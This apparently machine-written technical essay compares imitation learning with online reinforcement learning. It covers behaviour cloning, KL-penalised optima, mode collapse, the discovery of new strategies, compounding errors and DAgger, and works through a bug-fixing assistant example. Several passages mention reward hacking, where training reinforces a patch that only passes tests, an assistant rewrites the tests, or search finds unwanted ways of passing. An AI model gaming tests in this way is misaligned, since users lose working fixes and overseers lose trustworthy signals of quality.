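# Imitation learning and online reinforcement learning: coverage of behaviours and strength of goal pursuit

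## The two ways of training and the claim about them

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of teaching a machine to act. In imitation learning, a model is trained on records of someone doing a task and learns to predict what that person would do next. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, something scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Both are older than language models. In 1988 a neural network called ALVINN learned to steer a van from recordings of human driving, and researchers have since used imitation learning for helicopter flight, robot navigation and video games. Developers of today's language models usually use both methods, first training the model to imitate human text and later adding reinforcement learning.

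One advantage of imitation learning is that people can often demonstrate a task, such as grasping an object with a robot arm, far more easily than they can write a scoring rule for it, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Imitation also avoids exploration, the trial and error by which reinforcement learning finds out which actions score well, so it tends to need less data and to train more stably. Reinforcement learning can outperform the demonstrator, because a score can favour behaviour that is absent from the recorded demonstrations.

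A common view is that the two methods also produce different kinds of model: imitation learning produces one that covers many behaviours but pursues goals weakly, while a model trained with online reinforcement learning pursues goals strongly but has lost variety. Some of the disagreement about this arises because writers use "coverage" and "goal-directed" to mean different things.

### One assistant, trained twice

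Suppose a company wants an assistant that fixes bugs. A user reports that a hotel booking program leaves the last night off the bill. The assistant reads the report, opens some files, runs the program, edits the code and submits a patch.

At every step the assistant faces a *situation* (called a "state" in the technical literature), which consists of the report, the files it has opened and the output of whatever it has run so far. It then takes an *action*. Strictly, a language model's action is a single token, which is a word or piece of a word, but it is often easier to count a whole command or patch as one action. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so a language model is a policy. The *horizon*, written H, is the number of steps in the task, which here is a few dozen if one counts commands and many thousands if one counts tokens.

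The *reward* is a number given at each step. In this example, the program's tests determine it. Submitting a patch that passes earns 1 and every other step earns 0, so the total lies between 0 and 1 however long the job takes. Other tasks can give reward throughout. A walking robot might earn a point for every second it stays upright, so the possible total grows with the horizon.

The *expert* is whoever produced the logged behaviour, whether a person, a population or another model. Despite the name, Foster and colleagues let the expert be any policy and do not assume it is optimal. Here the expert is a crowd of programmers, some careful and some in a hurry.

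**Imitation.** The company starts with logs of n repair sessions, each a sequence of situations x and actions a. *Behaviour cloning* treats these logs as an ordinary prediction problem and looks for the policy π that maximises the summed log-probability of the logged actions:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi(a_h^i \mid x_h^i)$$

When developers apply the same procedure to an already trained language model, using chosen example responses, they call it supervised fine-tuning.

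Each round of training uses a batch of logged steps. In one of them, a programmer has reached the loop that adds up the nights and changes "less than" to "less than or equal to". If the policy had given that edit a probability of, say, 0.2, the update raises it a little, and because probabilities sum to one, other edits become slightly less likely. In another log, a different programmer reached the same loop and moved the end date forward by a day, so training raises the probability of that edit too. Nobody runs either patch, and the tests don't affect the update.

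Now suppose the logs hold 100 programmers at this loop. Sixty changed the comparison, thirty moved the end date, and ten added a flat surcharge, which makes the customer's own bill come out right and most other bills wrong. The objective for this step is

$$60\log p_1 + 30\log p_2 + 10\log p_3$$

and it reaches its maximum at probabilities of exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A perfect clone therefore writes the bad patch one time in ten, as the crowd did.

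**Reinforcement.** The company now lets the cloned assistant work on bugs by itself. The quantity to maximise is expected total reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right]$$

The small π under the expectation sign marks most of the difference between the two ways of training. It means that the average is taken over sessions that the policy itself produces. The essay *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021) makes this explicit in its version of the formula, where each action is sampled from the model and each new state follows from the previous state and action. In behaviour cloning, every situation in the sum comes from the expert's sessions, including situations that the assistant would never have reached on its own.

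Suppose the assistant attempts the booking bug ten times in one round. Six attempts change the comparison, three move the end date and one adds the surcharge. The surcharge attempt fails the tests and the other nine pass. A simple policy-gradient update (a standard form of reinforcement learning) subtracts the average score, 0.9, from each attempt's own score, which leaves +0.1 for each pass and −0.9 for the failure. It then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt in proportion to the result. If the policy were only a choice among three patches, with one adjustable number behind each, a step of size one would cut the probability of the surcharge from 10 per cent to about 8.8 per cent. The company then discards the ten attempts and the new policy makes ten more. After enough rounds the surcharge almost disappears. Expected reward is the same however the remaining probability is divided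 between the two good patches, so one of them can disappear too.

Reinforcement depends only on the tests, so if the surcharge had passed them, training would have reinforced it as readily as a real repair.

### Whose situations, and what signal

Moving from imitation learning to online reinforcement learning changes both the data and the training signal. The data changes from a fixed log (offline) to fresh sessions by the current policy (online, or *on-policy data*). The signal changes from what the expert did to how well the actions turned out. Either change can be made without the other, and each of the four combinations has its own method.

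| | Signal: the expert's action | Signal: reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline data** | Behaviour cloning | Decision Transformer |
| **Online data** | DAgger | Policy gradient |

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, also learns from an expert but doesn't rely on a fixed log. The assistant works on a bug, and a programmer then marks what he or she would have done at each point in the session. Those labels are added to the dataset, the assistant is trained again, and the new policy produces the next session. Training uses no score, but the assistant learns what a programmer would do after the assistant's own mistakes, including mistakes that a log of competent programmers may never contain. The drawback, as Foster and colleagues observe, is that access to an expert during training can be costly or impossible.

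Decision Transformer does the reverse by keeping the fixed log and adding reward to it. It labels each step of a logged session with the total reward that still lay ahead, and trains a model to predict the action from the situation and that label. When later given a high label, the model predicts the sort of action that had high labels in the log. A bug-fixing version would train on all 100 programmers, surcharges included, and then receive the label "passes". The training is plain supervised prediction, but the trained model's actions depend on the reward specified in the label.

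A method can also combine the two ways of training. *Online Decision Transformer*, by Zheng, Zhang and Grover, combines offline pretraining with online fine-tuning through interaction with the task. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes a model that first learns from human-generated data until it performs competently, then starts acting in its environment, with its new attempts added to the training data. The bug-fixing assistant is trained in much the same way.

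Training on online data requires a signal, such as expert labels or scores. If the assistant trained on its own sessions without one, the updates would cancel out on average and it would drift at random, because the expected gradient of a policy's log-probability over its own samples is zero.

### What "coverage" can mean

ALVINN's developers noticed that a human driver never strays far from the path, so their recordings had no examples of what to do when the van strayed. This is a gap in *data coverage*, which is how many of the relevant situations and actions a dataset contains.

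In what follows, *coverage* without a qualifier means how much probability a policy gives to the good responses one may later want from it. This can differ from the range of behaviour in its training logs. A small model may not learn everything in a large and varied log, and a model may give decent probability to a patch that appears in no log, because it has generalised from similar ones.

*Pass@k* is a measurement. It is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled attempts solves. For a single problem on which each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

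$$1-(1-p)^k$$

since all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The formula rewards small chances generously. At p = 0.01 a single attempt almost always fails, but a hundred attempts succeed 63 per cent of the time. For a set of problems one averages this expression over the problems, and the order matters: averaging p first and applying the formula afterwards gives a different and usually higher number.

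The number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model always solves half of a set of bugs and never solves the rest, while another solves each bug with probability 0.05 per attempt. On one attempt, the first scores 50 per cent and the second 5 per cent. With more attempts, the first stays at 50 per cent, while the second overtakes it at fourteen attempts and reaches 99 per cent at a hundred. Which model is better depends on whether the user can run a hundred attempts and recognise one that worked.

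Pass@k is a common stand-in for coverage, but it measures only success on the current tests, and coverage also depends on what people may want later. The cloned assistant fixes the booking bug with probability 0.9, split between two good patches. A narrower policy that changed the comparison 90 per cent of the time and otherwise added the surcharge would have the same pass@k for every k. Suppose changing the comparison turns out to break another department's invoices. The clone still produces its other patch with probability 0.3, so ten attempts will find it 97 per cent of the time, while the narrow policy has no other working patch.

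*Diversity*, a looser term still, is how varied a policy's responses to one prompt are, regardless of their quality. For example, a policy that produces fifty different patches, all of which fail, is diverse but has no coverage of the solution.

### Goal-directedness and capability

Researchers use *goal-directedness* to mean, roughly, the extent to which a system uses its abilities to bring about a particular outcome, and *capability* to mean the abilities themselves. In everyday talk, people treat the two as the same thing because a system that does well usually has some of both.

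Goal-directedness is awkward to measure because one has to compare what a system does with what it could have done. A success rate alone doesn't show whether a system is capable or goal-directed. For example, one assistant might be able to find almost any fault when the prompt asks it to be careful, but otherwise write whatever a typical programmer would have written, including the surcharge. Another might know much less about code, but rerun the tests after every edit and keep going until they pass. The first is more capable and the second is more goal-directed, but the second may well score higher on a set of easy bugs.

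Informal usage complicates the term "goal directed" further. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *How would a language model become goal directed* asks whether it means trying to take actions that push the environment towards a certain goal state. Another remark in the discussion is that chess engines already do this but consider only legal moves as means, and that the worry is about systems for which anything in the world could serve as a means. A system can therefore pursue a goal strongly while using a narrow range of means. For example, an assistant that edits code until the tests pass may pursue that result as strongly as one that rewrites the tests, but only the second has widened its choice of means.

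### The claim as an Alignment Forum comment put it

On 9 June 2021 the pseudonymous essayist gwern posted a link to the Decision Transformer on the discussion site LessWrong, under the title *“Decision Transformer” (Tool AIs are secret Agent AIs)*. The title plays on his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, in which a Tool AI only computes or predicts and leaves all action to humans, while an Agent AI acts by itself. The Decision Transformer seems to fit the first description because it only predicts logged sequences, but it pursued high scores when prompted to.

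John Schulman, then a researcher at OpenAI, commented on that post in June 2021 or later. He thought a model trained by maximum likelihood on offline data would be less goal-directed than one trained by repeatedly reinforcing its own samples. He considered the offline model "still somewhat goal directed" because it has to simulate a goal-directed agent to predict one well. For example, working out where the missing night went helps the model predict the next edit of a programmer who is looking for it. But he wrote that the offline model is "mostly concerned with covering all possibilities", so its training puts little emphasis on this kind of reasoning. He also wrote that over multiple iterations of reinforcement, quality and goal-directedness can increase "at the expense of coverage/diversity".

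The comment is a few sentences of reasoning from an experienced practitioner, with no experiment behind it. It compares training on offline data, with the expert's actions as the signal, to training on online data, with reward as the signal. Because the two methods differ in both data and signal, if the second model is more goal-directed, the cause could be the reward, the practice in situations its own actions led to, or both.

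The comment also treats a gain in quality as a gain in goal-directedness, which is not always right. It is a fair description of the booking example, because the assistant could write both good patches before any reinforcement began. The reward only stopped it from writing the bad one, so it made fuller use of an ability it already had. If the assistant had at first been unable to find the fault and had learned to through practice, the same rise in test scores would have been a gain in capability.

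## Three views of how they differ

People who hold what could be called the *trade-off view* accept a mathematical argument that reinforcement learning improves quality but reduces coverage. Others hold the *ingredients view*, that most of the difference comes from the loss function, the range of policies the model can represent and the contents of the dataset, and that whether the data is logged or fresh explains rather little. On the *discovery view*, online training adds behaviours, because trial and error finds solutions that no demonstrator showed.

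### The trade-off view: why a clone covers its data

The argument starts from the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions q and p over possible responses y, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The value is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. The sum is weighted by q, so swapping the distributions usually changes the result. The weights come from the data or some other target in the *forward* direction, and from the model in the *reverse* direction.

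Behaviour cloning maximises the average log-probability of the logged responses. If the logs come from a distribution q and there are plenty of them, that average is close to

$$\sum_y q(y)\log\pi(y)=-H(q)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

where H(q) is the entropy of the data, a measure of their variety. Training can't change H(q), so raising the likelihood of the logs is the same as lowering the forward KL divergence from the data to the model.

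*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) works out what this implies for a behaviour that the model neglects. Take any group of responses that makes up a share a of the data, and suppose the model gives the group a total probability of c. The divergence is then at least

$$a\log\frac{a}{c}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-c}$$

which grows without limit as c approaches zero. For a group with 5 per cent of the data, the bound is 0.04 if the model gives it 1 per cent, 0.26 at one in ten thousand and 0.49 at one in a million. A clone that dropped the behaviour entirely would have an infinite loss.

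The penalty rises slowly, though. Each tenfold cut in the model's probability adds only about 0.12 here, so a small or briefly trained model can give a rare behaviour much less probability than its share of the data. The penalty also helps preserve only behaviours that appear in the data.

In the reverse direction, a response that the model never produces contributes zero to the sum, however much probability the target gives it. But if the target is split evenly between two answers and the model produces only one, that answer exceeds its share and the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, whereas the forward divergence would be infinite. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, therefore goes slightly too far when it concludes that a model can collapse onto a single peak of the target without penalty.

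### Maximising reward with a KL penalty

When developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Call the starting policy π₀, the reward R and the strength of the penalty b. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(y)]-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines. Treat the probability of each response as a free number, and add a Lagrange multiplier λ to keep the sum of the probabilities at one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability is zero:

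$$R(y)-b\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + R(y)/b plus a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials then gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/b}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. New probability is therefore proportional to old probability times exp(reward / b), and a weaker penalty makes the reward count for more. The formula is older than its use in language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

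Putting the optimum back into the objective shows that the penalised reward of any policy π equals

$$b\log Z-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Maximising it therefore means minimising the reverse KL divergence from π to the optimum. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional wisdom drawn from this. On this view, supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence and so keeps some probability on every peak of the target, while reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence and moves quickly to a few peaks, losing coverage of the others.

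### Five ways to fix a bug

Suppose the bug-fixing company's logs contain five strategies. The policy picks a strategy for each bug, and the reward for a strategy is its success rate. The clone picks each strategy as often as it appears in the logs. The last two columns show the results of the formula for the optimum, with the clone as the starting policy.

| Strategy | Success rate | Clone | b = 0.25 | b = 0.1 |
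|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the line in the error message | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.085 | 0.002 |
| Copy the fix for a similar bug | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.211 | 0.027 |
| Write a failing test, then repair | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.522 | 0.729 |
| Rerun the program unchanged | 0 | 0.10 | 0.009 | under 0.001 |
| Find the change that caused the bug | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.174 | 0.243 |
| **Overall success** | | 41% | 75% | 89% |
| **Effective number of strategies** | | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

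At b = 0.25, the old probability of writing a failing test is multiplied by exp(0.9/0.25), or about 37, while that of editing the line in the error message is multiplied by only about 2.2. The results for all five strategies are then divided by their total so that they sum to one. The effective number of strategies is the exponential of the entropy. It is five if the policy uses all five equally often, and one if it uses only one.

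The trade-off here is that success more than doubles while variety halves. The example also shows what people mean when they say a clone pursues goals weakly. The clone can carry out both of the strategies that work nine times in ten, but it uses them on only one bug in five. At b = 0.1, the policy uses them on 97 per cent of bugs without having learned any new technique.

The suppression can be severe because a difference in reward appears in the exponent. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that weak penalties therefore tend to give an optimum with a single peak. At b = 0.001, if a strategy succeeds one percentage point less often than its rival, its probability relative to that rival falls by a factor of about 22,000.

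The shares of the two strategies with a success rate of 0.9 are in a ratio of 3 to 1 in the logs, and this ratio is the same for every value of b because both shares are multiplied by the same factor. The rarer strategy's share rises from 5 per cent to 24 per cent. As b approaches zero, success approaches 90 per cent and the effective number of strategies approaches 1.75, so neither takes over completely. This optimum reduces variety by removing the worse strategies, and doesn't change the balance between equally good ones.

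Coverage of good responses has improved if the success rates are a good guide to what the company will want. But if they understate the value of copying an earlier fix, the fall in copying from 30 per cent to under 3 per cent is a loss.

GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) count even the preserved 3 to 1 ratio as part of the problem, since weakening the penalty never makes a correct but unusual answer more likely relative to a correct and common one. They compare the optimum with an even spread over all good answers, whereas critics of reinforcement learning usually compare it with the starting model. They propose raising the reward of good but rare answers. In the example, at b = 0.1, the two strategies would become equally likely if the rarer one received an extra reward of 0.1 × log 3, or about 0.11.

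### How training loses good answers anyway

Actual training runs often use a very small penalty or none, and they estimate the best update from a limited number of attempts. Either can cause the model to stop producing some answers that are as good as the ones it keeps.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) analyses the case with no penalty and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Expected reward is then the total probability of the correct answers. As with the two good booking patches, splitting that probability differently among them doesn't change the expected reward, so the final split depends on how training proceeds.

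Suppose the policy gives each of those two patches a probability of 45 per cent, with 10 per cent for the surcharge. In ten attempts it might by chance change the comparison six times, move the end date three times and add the surcharge once. Every passing attempt gets the same credit, so changing the comparison is reinforced twice as much as moving the end date. The policy is then more likely to change the comparison in the next ten attempts, and that patch will probably get more credit again. With a different first batch, the other patch could have become the more likely one.

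Once a patch is rare, it tends to stay rare. A patch with a probability of 1 per cent has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a round of ten attempts. When it doesn't appear, it gets no reinforcement, and it loses probability as the other patch gains. Lochab and colleagues prove that one should expect this gap to widen under GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each attempt against the average of its group.

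Sampling luck isn't the only cause. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, remove it by letting training follow the exact gradient of expected reward. For a policy with one adjustable number behind each outcome, they show that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. If two outcomes are equally good, their advantages are equal and the likelier one pulls ahead, simply because its update has a larger probability in front.

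The original booking example shows this, with starting probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent and no sampling noise. The ratio between the two good patches starts at 2 to 1. It rises to about 4 to 1 when exact training has reduced the surcharge's probability to 1 per cent, and to about 10 to 1 when that probability reaches 0.1 per cent.

Collapse is not inevitable among equally good answers, although Sinha and colleagues call it unavoidable. Without noise, two patches with exactly equal probabilities would stay equal, and the drift slows as failures become rare, because the advantage of a passing attempt shrinks towards zero. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the original ratio between the patches' probabilities. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, finding that diversity keeps falling during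 training without the penalty, while with it some diversity survives but accuracy on the training problems is lower. The penalty may also keep a weak starting model from learning what it needs. A developer can therefore keep variety, but usually has to accept less reward.

### The ingredients view

People who hold the ingredients view can accept all of this mathematics. They object that it describes particular choices of reward, loss and model, which one can change without moving between offline and online data.

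*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that penalised reinforcement learning can fully recover a target with several peaks if the reward is suitable. The reward for each response is set to b times the logarithm of the ratio of its desired probability to its current probability. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels the current probability and leaves the desired one. A company could use this reward to keep all five bug-fixing strategies at 20 per cent each. On this view, reinforcement learning narrows a model when the reward is a simple pass or fail, but the training method itself doesn't require narrowing.

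Researchers disagree about how much the direction of the KL divergence matters. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) blames the reverse direction for reasoning models' tendency to settle on one solution, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have focused on reverse KL and overlooked other divergences that might preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, finding that replacing a reverse penalty with a forward one changes the target of training but doesn't reliably broaden it. In their analysis, coverage depends more on the strength of the penalty and on the size of the rewards relative to the starting probabilities.

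GX-Chen and colleagues have the stronger argument when the model is flexible. The forward and reverse divergences are both zero only when the policy equals its target, so a model that can represent the target and trains to completion ends up there either way. The direction matters when the model can't match the target, or when training stops early. Suppose the target has two separate peaks and the policy can only form one. Minimising the forward divergence stretches the policy over both peaks and the gap between them, so the policy produces poor answers from the gap. Minimising the reverse divergence puts the policy on one peak and loses the other. How much the direction matters therefore depends partly on which policies the model can represent.

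It is also possible to change the loss while keeping the data online. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, compare two objectives for a model that solves a problem with probability p. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p. Maximum likelihood would maximise the average of log p, whose gradient is the same except for a factor of 1/p. For a bug that the assistant fixes half the time, the factor is 2, and for one that it fixes once in a hundred attempts, the factor is 100. Tajwar and colleagues also show that the gradient of log p is a weighted sum of the gradients of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on:

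$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of the sum, success on a single attempt. Their method approximates more terms by sampling more of the model's own attempts, so it trains on fresh data with an objective close to that of imitation learning.

The factor 1/p helps with coverage by shifting effort towards hard problems, which is a different sort of coverage from the variety in the booking example. On any one problem, the factor changes the size of the update but not its direction, so it wouldn't by itself stop one good patch from crowding out another.

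The training data also matter, since supervised fine-tuning on the work of one careful programmer can produce a narrow assistant without any reinforcement. The conventional wisdom can even reverse when a model learns a new task after an old one. If the new dataset contains no examples of the old task, the forward divergence does not penalise the model for losing the old behaviour. Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement may then damage that behaviour less, because it adjusts responses the model already produces in the new task. In a policy with several peaks, it can move one peak without taking probability from the others.

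For imitation, Foster and colleagues defend a version of the ingredients view. They argue that the gap between offline and online imitation looked large partly because earlier theory measured error by counting mistakes instead of using the logarithmic loss. They also argue that, without further assumptions about the policy class, collecting expert labels online can't beat cloning in their worst-case comparison. Neither method uses a reward, so the result is about whether a model learns from situations the expert reached or ones it reached itself, and doesn't show what adding a reward would do.

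*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) does include reward, and it gives the argument in its most general form. It considers a dataset in which people have marked the better response in each pair. An offline method fits the policy directly to those comparisons. An online method first fits a reward model, which scores each response, and then uses those scores to train the policy on its own samples. Fitting a reward model can lose some of the information in the comparisons, and sampling from the policy can't add any.

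They prove that the two routes end at the same policy under idealised conditions: exact optimisation, no penalty for moving away from a starting policy, and a reward model that can express exactly the same scores as the policy. The log-probability that a policy gives to a response can itself serve as a score. Suppose the score that best explains the comparisons is log π̂(y), for some policy π̂. Offline training would find π̂ directly. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which is a KL penalty for moving away from equal probabilities with b = 1, has its optimum at exp(log π̂(y)), which is π̂(y), so it finds the same policy.

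Swamy and colleagues accept that online training tends to do better in practice, and favour an explanation based on problems whose answers are easier to check than to produce. The information argument applies only to a reward model learned from a fixed set of judgements. When the bug-fixing assistant runs a new patch against the tests, the result gives it information that wasn't in the logs, and it can get more with every attempt.

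### The discovery view

The discovery view builds on those new facts. A perfect clone of the five-strategy logs succeeds 41 per cent of the time. A policy that used only the best strategies in the logs would succeed 90 per cent of the time, and doing better would require a strategy that isn't in them. Such a strategy can still earn a high reward when the policy tries it, even though nobody demonstrated it.

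The usual examples come from games. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the widespread belief that language models trained on checkable answers develop new ways of reasoning, much as agents that learned Atari games and Go found new strategies and surpassed human players. They dispute that belief for language models but describe its appeal fairly. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* argues that a model that mimics human data should perform at about the upper end of human ability, and that going further is a reason to continue training online. Swamy (2026) adds in his doctoral thesis that developers are approaching the limits of the human-generated data they can collect from the internet, and that agents that gather their own experience might in theory get past those limits.

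The formula for the optimum allows this. A language model gives almost every response some small probability. Suppose the clone uses a sixth strategy once in 10,000 bugs, and that strategy succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Its share in the optimum is about 0.1 per cent at b = 0.1, but about 80 per cent at b = 0.01. With a weak enough penalty, the same exponential that eliminates mediocre strategies can make a very rare one the policy's normal behaviour.

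Training can reinforce a strategy only after the policy has tried it, and on the discovery view, repeated online rounds can make rare strategies more likely to be tried. Suppose a repair needs two unusual habits, such as recording every database query and replaying an old booking, and the clone shows each of them independently in 1 per cent of attempts. Both appear together in one attempt in 10,000. But if each habit also helps a little on its own, reinforcement can make each one common separately. When the policy uses each half the time, both appear together in one attempt in four. The odds would have stayed at one in 10,000 if every attempt had been sampled from the original clone, but each online round starts from the policy that the previous round produced.

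The argument is weakest when partial progress gets no reward. If the tests pass only when both habits appear together, training reinforces neither habit until the assistant happens to show both in the same attempt, which is rare.

It is also hard to define a new behaviour. Yue and colleagues point out that even tokens drawn at random would eventually spell out a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. No behaviour would be new if attempts were unlimited, so a useful definition has to refer to what the starting model could produce within a feasible number of attempts. Two researchers who allow different numbers may classify the same behaviour differently.

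Surpassing the demonstrators doesn't obviously require online data, either. In *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, Levine argues that an agent that aims directly at an end goal, and infers patterns of human behaviour from large amounts of data, could accomplish some goals much more effectively than people do. As an example of what is missing, he says that ChatGPT almost never asks the user a clarifying question. A system that chose its words as steps towards a later outcome would have a reason to ask. Levine expects the gain to come from maximising the outcome, and he thinks logged data could supply much of what is needed. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* puts more weight on action, and predicts that systems that act on their own will be more intelligent than systems limited to prediction.

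### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about whether a clone's mistakes compound. If an early error leads the clone into unfamiliar situations, where it makes more errors, then practice in the situations its own actions lead to provides something that a better loss function may not. If a well-trained clone mostly avoids this problem, the ingredients view is more plausible.

The trade-off and discovery views disagree most directly about which problems a model can solve after reinforcement learning when it has many attempts at each. If training reduces variety, the trained model should fail on some problems that the starting model could solve, while if training leads to discovery, it should solve some that the starting model couldn't. Both can happen in the same model on different problems, so the starting model's coverage and the length of training probably matter a good deal.

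The data source and the training signal usually change together, so separating their effects requires controlled experiments. These can keep the reward and change only where the data come from, or keep the data online and change the objective.

The 41 per cent in the example describes a clone that copies the whole crowd, so it does not show how weakly every clone pursues goals. A clone that can tell from its prompt that a careful programmer is at work might use the best strategies nearly every time. If the discovery view is right, a search that finds repairs nobody demonstrated can also find unwanted ways of passing the tests. This bears on whether imitation is the safer way to train.

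## Whether the errors of a cloned policy compound

*ALVINN* describes a road-following network that Pomerleau first trained on simulated road images. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) reports that a later version learned to drive a converted van in under five minutes by copying a person at the wheel. Because the person hardly ever drifted off course, the recordings did not show the network how to recover after straying.

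If the network steers a little too far to the right, the next camera image shows the road from an angle that no recording contains. The next steering command is then less reliable, and the van may drift further. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes this as a vicious cycle of errors and credits Pomerleau with first observing the problem in 1989. A policy can predict held-out recordings very well and still drive badly, because those recordings come from the expert's driving, while on the road the policy must handle situations produced by its own.

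Recording more good driving would add few examples of recovery, because ALVINN's van only strays when someone steers it badly. A longer recording would, however, include more passing cars, since other drivers supply them. According to *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, a typical four-minute training run included few or no passing cars, and ALVINN could drive erratically when one later appeared. Pomerleau made the missing recovery examples artificially, by shifting the recorded images as if the van were off-centre and pairing each one with the steering that would bring it back.

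### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a cloned policy's extra loss, compared with its expert's, can grow with the square of the horizon.

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the steps of the expert's own sessions. Until its first mistake, the clone meets the same situations as the expert and loses nothing extra. The probability that it has made a mistake by any given step is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step so far, which can't exceed Hε. In the worst case, it loses 1 at every step after a mistake. The expected extra loss at each step is therefore at most Hε, and adding this up over H steps gives

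$$L(\pi)\le L(\pi^*)+H^2\varepsilon$$

where L is expected total loss and π* is the expert.

Take a clone with an error rate of 1 per cent per step, and suppose its first error costs 1 at that step and at every later one. The probability of at least one error in the first t steps is 1 − 0.99^t, so the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(1-0.99^t\right)$$

The table compares this with a clone that makes errors at the same rate but corrects each one immediately, so each error counts as 1 and has no further effect.

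| Steps | Never recovers | Recovers at once | Bound, H²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 | 10,000 |

When the task lengthens from 10 to 100 steps, the loss of the clone that never recovers grows 70-fold. From 100 to 1,000 steps it grows only about 24-fold, because by then the clone is off course most of the time and its loss can't exceed 1 per step. The loss therefore grows quadratically only while the clone is still fairly unlikely to make an error over the whole task.

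The two middle columns come from the same error rate, so a developer can't determine which clone he has by measuring its error rate on the expert's sessions.

Losses of this kind can also occur in sequence prediction, which is closer to writing text than to driving. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a model learns to predict the next item from the correct previous item, but in use has only its own previous output. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the formula for this example gives about 29 wrong outputs in a sequence of 100.

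The bound describes how much damage a given error rate can do, but not what error rate cloning would produce. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, behaviour cloning copies the expert perfectly after a single demonstration. The example relies on a policy that makes mistakes at a certain rate, and cloning would not have produced such a policy there.

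### DAgger and recoverability

Another way to supply the missing examples of recovery is to let the learner make mistakes during training and ask the expert what to do next. DAgger does this in rounds. The first round uses the expert's own recordings. In each later round, the current policy does the task, the expert labels the situations it reached with the correct actions, and the developer trains a new policy on all the data gathered so far. After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. Ross and colleagues also let the expert control some steps in early rounds, because a poor first policy may otherwise collect many situations that a better one would never reach. But they found that the simplest version, where the expert acts only in the first round, often works best.

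Fitting each new policy to the whole pool means choosing the policy that would have done best over all rounds so far. For suitable loss functions, this guarantees that the average loss over many rounds comes close to the loss of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Each round tests the current policy in the situations it has just reached by itself, so if the average loss is low, at least one of the policies must have a low error rate in the situations it reaches, which ALVINN's recordings could not guarantee.

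How much a low error rate is worth depends on *recoverability*. This is the largest extra loss, u, that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε now stands for the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, then

$$L(\pi)\le L(\pi^*)+u\,H\,\varepsilon$$

We can see why by handing a task from the expert to the learner one step at a time. At first the expert takes every step. Then the learner takes the first step and the expert takes the rest, then the learner takes the first two, and so on. Each change affects the loss only if the learner and the expert would have chosen different actions at that step, in which case the loss rises by at most u. There are H changes, and on average the two disagree with probability ε, so the total increase is at most uHε.

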